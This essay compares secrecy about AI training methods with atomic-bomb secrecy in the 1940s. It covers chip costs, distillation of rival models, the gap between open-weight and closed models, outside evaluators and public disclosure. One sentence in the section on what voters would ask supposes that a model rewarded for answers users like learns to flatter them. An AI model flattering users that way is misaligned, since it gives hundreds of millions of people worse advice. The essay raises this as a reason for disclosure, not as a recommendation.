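Chips are the nearest thing AI has to plutonium, because developers need them both to train a model and to run it, and they are still scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, reports that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Smuggling eases the scarcity somewhat. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,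 mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, which is about what Anthropic alone spends on computing in a month.

Falling costs are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to control AI by controlling chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, so after a year it was

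(1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 0.08

of what it had been, a thirteenfold drop. If plutonium had behaved like this, the money that paid for one bomb's worth in 1945 would have paid for about 170 bombs' worth in 1947.

These are prices for running a model, not for training one, and they may exaggerate how fast the need for chips is falling. The price of a new level of performance drops fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter, and Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge extra for being the only seller. A reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors may also be subsidizing the prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving one set of mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year while the cost of solving another fell only about threefold, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

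Even the slower rates would matter. Someone who has copied or downloaded a model needs chips only to run it, and the prices measure the cost of running it. Plutonium production never shrank to desktop scale, but Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. His argument is right about competition for customers but less reassuring about misuse, since a person who wants to do harm only needs a model that is good enough, even if someone else has a better one.

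This difference favors less disclosure of training methods as well as weights. A method that halves the compute a model needs has much the same effect as doubling everyone's supply of chips. If governments hope to limit dangerous AI by keeping track of large clusters, efficient methods are the training details most worth hiding, as centrifuge designs once were. The argument doesn't apply to total compute, cost or data sources, because knowing them does little to help a rival train an equivalent model with less compute.

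### What a rival can learn by asking questions

Competitors can study an AI product by using it, whereas nobody could buy an atomic bomb in 1946 and take it apart. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and a competitor's engineers can sign up like anyone else.

In a technique called distillation, an imitator sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them, just as it would train on text from the web. The imitator doesn't need the strong model's weights, its training data or any description of how its developer trained it.

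DeepSeek tested how well a model can learn from another model's answers in the January 2025 paper that introduced R1. Its researchers trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba by large-scale reinforcement learning, the approach behind R1. They trained another copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. For a model of this size, learning from R1's answers helped more than using R1's training method. On a difficult high school mathematics contest, the copy trained on the examples solved about 73 percent of the problems, compared with 47 percent for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

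In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the accusation, and the count doesn't show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

The count does suggest what imitation can and can't replace. If an average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be

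16 million × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ tokens

or about a thousandth of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Even at 10,000 tokens each, it would be about 1 percent. An imitator still has to pay for pretraining and needs the chips to do it. What it can copy cheaply is the behavior that the leader spent its later stages of training, and many failed experiments, to produce.

A developer can also limit what its model's answers reveal. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek's researchers could train on R1's complete reasoning, so someone copying a closed model would probably get worse results than they did.

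Rivals also follow each other's publications more closely than they did in the 1940s. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that in 1940 Soviet physicists published measurements of how well graphite and heavy water slow neutrons, and that the countries with the most to gain apparently didn't notice. Rivals would hardly miss an important AI method today. A published method may therefore help AI developers more than a published measurement helped physicists, even though the developers need it less.

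On balance, the public availability of AI products favors more disclosure. Keeping a method secret protects less when a competitor can buy samples of what the method produced. The public learns much less from using these products than a competitor does. A novelist, for example, can't find out by talking to a chatbot whether her books were in the training data.

### Ninety-three days

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their lag behind the best closed models looks like a measure of how long secrecy delays competitors. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

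Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla used data from METR on how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can finish half the time. For the closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, and the open models were about 4.4 months behind. The best closed model could therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. In computer security the gap was wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

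All of these gaps are short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven, France 15 and China 19. Ord estimates that spying saved the Soviets only one or two years, slightly less than Holloway's estimate. Ord also thinks that even if an AI developer matched the security of Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. The open-weight gap is toward the short end of that range, and most of these companies presumably didn't need a spy.

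Ord thinks such leaks mean a developer has to do its safety work alongside the rest, not at the end. A lead of 93 days strengthens his point. He admits that Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions, such as a supply of committed communists in British and American universities, but AI companies have given their rivals easier ways to learn.

It would be a mistake, though, to read the gap directly as the time that secrecy buys. That time is a difference between two gaps:

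time bought = gap with secrecy − gap without secrecy

and only one of them is observable. If the leaders published everything tomorrow, companies with fewer chips and less money would still be behind. Suppose they would be two months behind. Then secrecy accounts for only two months of a four-month gap, and the rest comes from hardware and spending. China's shortage of advanced chips makes this plausible. It also makes the short gap more striking, because companies that can keep within a few months of the leaders on much less hardware evidently know most of what the leaders know.

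There are other reasons to think the true gap is longer than the measured one. Raschka and Mozilla compare models that people can use, but Anthropic's pretraining figures from December 2026 included three models it had not released. If a leading developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its rivals are three months further behind than the scores indicate.

Benchmarks can also misstate how far behind open models are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should measure the whole history of the gap with one fixed set of tests, because each test belongs to a particular era of AI. In their view, nobody used DeepSeek's R1, a celebrated open model, for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they thought GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. If they are right, the open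 models of early 2025 were further behind than their scores implied, and the gap in useful work has since narrowed.

Imitation complicates the measurement further, because the gap reflects how quickly a company can follow a product that is on sale, not how long it would need to develop one alone. If the leaders stopped selling their best models and used them only in-house, competitors could no longer copy those models' answers, and the gap might grow considerably. Keeping the product secret would then delay competitors in a way that keeping training methods secret does not.

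According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, since the leaders have most of the chips and open developers have relied partly on having someone to follow.

The gap is weak evidence for more disclosure, because it suggests that hiding methods from well-funded companies delays them by months rather than years, and perhaps by only a few months. Even a short delay can be valuable if someone uses it for a specific purpose, such as replacing vulnerable encryption. A developer that cites safety as its reason for withholding a method should be able to name that purpose.

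### Who can overrule the company?

Groves, Tolman and Truman were government officials when they decided what to publish. They made mistakes, but Congress could question them and change the law, and in 1946 it did. An AI company decides for itself which training details to release, and secrecy usually helps its business. When it cites safety as a reason for withholding a fact, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have published that fact if it had no competitors.

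That contrast is real, but it makes the government look better than it was. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how secrecy damaged thinking within the government. Groves was at first responsible for building factories, but he gradually gained control over research, security and intelligence, and then a part in high policy. He could win an argument by pointing out that his opponent had not seen the secret evidence. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard believed that the Soviet Union could find good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly soon, but they could not make the case effectively because of rules on who could discuss what. Truman's belief in early 1946 that the American monopoly would last came directly from Groves.

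War planners were no better informed. In January 1946 a military committee drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities. It called for 98 atomic bombs and another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. None of the bombers' planned bases had the pits needed to load the weapons.

Ord writes that in 1941, after Roosevelt set up a small group of senior officials to decide nuclear policy, Bush told the project's scientists not to consider or discuss policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the most insightful thinking about the bomb came from scientists and the politicians had little time for the subject. He thinks the government should have asked the scientists for written advice that it was free to ignore.

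The public was also badly wrong, but it overestimated Soviet progress. In October 1947, about 60 percent of Americans polled thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity, when it was two years away from testing one. Secrecy had left Groves just as mistaken, even with his access to nearly every secret, and he expected the American monopoly to last for many years.

These examples come from a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too much on one. They also mention that secrecy can help governments cooperate, as when Richard Nixon's administration approached China without having to defend every step to a hostile public. Still, the examples show that putting an official in charge doesn't solve the problem. Groves needed someone else who could see the same evidence and was free to disagree openly.

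AI companies have begun to give such people access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

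Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners who work inside large banks. The arrangement is more open in one respect, because METR publishes its findings, while American bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. But it is much weaker in another, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while bank examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't choose them or send them away.

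The evaluators also have a narrower job than the scientists who reviewed nuclear documents in 1946. Those scientists judged whether the country would gain more from releasing a particular paper than from keeping it secret. METR judges how dangerous a company's models and practices are. It can say that Anthropic should publish its training compute, but it has no power to release the figure. No one outside either company is authorized to weigh the public benefit of a training detail against the help it would give a rival and decide whether to release it.

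AI companies are less free to keep secrets than Groves was during the war. He could keep a newspaper quiet and turn a congressman away. Courts and regulators can make a company disclose facts it would not have volunteered, as when a judge issues an order in a copyright suit. A company also has to tell investors what it is spending, and its unhappy employees can leave for a competitor. But these disclosures depend on what a lawsuit or share sale happens to require, which is often not what a voter would ask about first.

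The difference in motive and authority therefore favors more disclosure, especially to a reviewer the company did not pick. That doesn't mean everything a reviewer sees should be public. A government reviewer with the sole right to decide could also end up acting as Groves did, which is a reason to have several reviewers with the right to publish their disagreements.

### No Hiroshima

According to Ord, one of the most important nuclear secrets was that a bomb could work. At first nobody knew this even roughly. In 1939 a French physicist estimated that a bomb would need many tons of uranium, but less than a year later two physicists in Britain thought a pound or two might be enough. A British report of 1941 put the cost of a uranium-235 plant at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

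A government considering a bomb project was therefore bidding in a strange auction, in which it would lose its money if it didn't spend enough and could not find out beforehand how much was enough. It makes sense to pay a cost *c* for something worth *V* only if the probability of success, *p*, is high enough:

*p* × *V* > *c*

If a bomb was worth five times its cost, a government could justify building one only if it thought the chance of success was at least 20 percent. In 1941, a sensible minister might have put the chance above or below that. After the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, he could put it close to 100 percent, and later secrecy could not lower it.

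AI developers reveal what is possible gradually, rather than on a single day. Each new model shows that a slightly higher level of ability can be reached, and competitors adjust their budgets a little. A company that hides its methods but sells the result reveals this several times a year. The clearest case is OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek matched within four months.

Some secrets about feasibility do remain. Until OpenAI published its pretraining scores in November 2026, for example, competitors could not be sure that larger pretraining runs were still worthwhile. A company might also have an unreleased model with abilities that no one outside expects. By staying silent, the company would hide that those abilities are possible, which is the same kind of fact that Hiroshima revealed about the atomic bomb.

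The lack of a threshold also hurts the public. In 1945 everyone learned of the atomic bomb on the same day, and Congress was debating a law within months. Hatz cites several writers who doubt that governments will agree on the risks of AI as they did on the danger of the bomb, because no comparable event has settled the matter. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue that anyone could understand what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas the ways AI might go wrong are subtler and often depend on theory. There may not be an obvious moment for legislators to ask how companies train their models for a long time.

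Gradual progress also makes it hard to know when a lead stops mattering. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, more weapons add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. A government that expects every step to bring an advantage will be reluctant to let its companies reveal anything, however old. The 1945 rules had no expiry date, but officials could at least imagine the information becoming harmless.

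This difference affects the timing of disclosure, not the amount. A single Smyth Report on AI training would soon be out of date, so the useful precedent is the yearly count of warheads, published on a schedule. A schedule would also let rivals infer less from a company's silence. If a company publishes its figures only when it chooses, its rivals will study every gap, as Flerov did when fission papers stopped appearing in journals.

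### What a voter would ask

A citizen in 1946 who wanted to judge nuclear policy needed to know how many bombs there were, what they cost and what they did to people. How engineers had separated the uranium mattered little to that judgment, since uranium and plutonium bombs could both destroy a city.

Much of what the public would want to know about AI training is similarly separate from technique, and a competitor who read it would still have to work out how to train the model. Total compute and spending show how large the project is and which laws apply to it. A list of data sources lets authors and patients find out whether a company used their work or records. A hospital or school can use safety test results to judge what it is buying.

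The separation isn't perfect. A low compute figure can reveal efficient methods, as Anthropic's did. A competitor can use a list of data sources to decide what data to acquire. A failed safety test can show attackers a model's weaknesses, though a company can withhold the details until it has fixed the fault, much as the Pentagon panel of 1970 recommended for weapons. These are reasons to publish some facts later or in less detail, and they are weaker than the reasons for hiding a bomb design.

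Accountability for AI reaches further into the technical work than accountability for the bomb did, because a model's behavior, unlike a bomb's, depends on how its developer trained it. If a company rewards its model for answers that users like, the model may learn to flatter them, and hundreds of millions of people will get worse advice. A voter therefore has good reason to ask what the training rewarded, which is a question about methods.

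Companies could disclose much about which behaviors they reward in training without giving away their most valuable techniques for making that training efficient. A developer can say that it trained a model to refuse certain requests, to admit uncertainty or to keep users talking for longer, and still withhold the algorithm, the number of examples and the experiments that failed. Those withheld details would mostly interest competitors, while a parent or a regulator would want to know what the model was trained to do.

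Nuclear inspectors can check a total without exposing the details behind it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspectors have checked what countries declare. The strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures. An earlier version concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed hidden ones. Governments gave inspectors wider powers after Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting.

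Baker thinks a similar system could work for training runs that need thousands of specialized chips. Mechanisms built into the chips would record enough for an inspector to confirm that a developer had followed an agreed rule, without revealing its data or software. Companies and governments would worry about spies, but nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. The chip mechanisms would need more research before anyone could rely on them, and they would not cover small clusters. For the largest training runs, they could let an outsider check the compute total a company publishes.

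Some developers already disclose far more. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The Swiss model is poor evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic could safely publish, because it is not a frontier model and its makers had no shareholders who might object. But it shows that a developer can fully account for its training data when it plans to from the start.

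This last difference is the clearest argument for more disclosure. In the 1940s, the public most needed to know the size of the nuclear stockpile, but the stockpile was so small that an enemy could have used the number. In most cases, a frontier developer's data sources and safety results contain no comparable military secret. Where they do, the company can withhold that part and say that it has done so.
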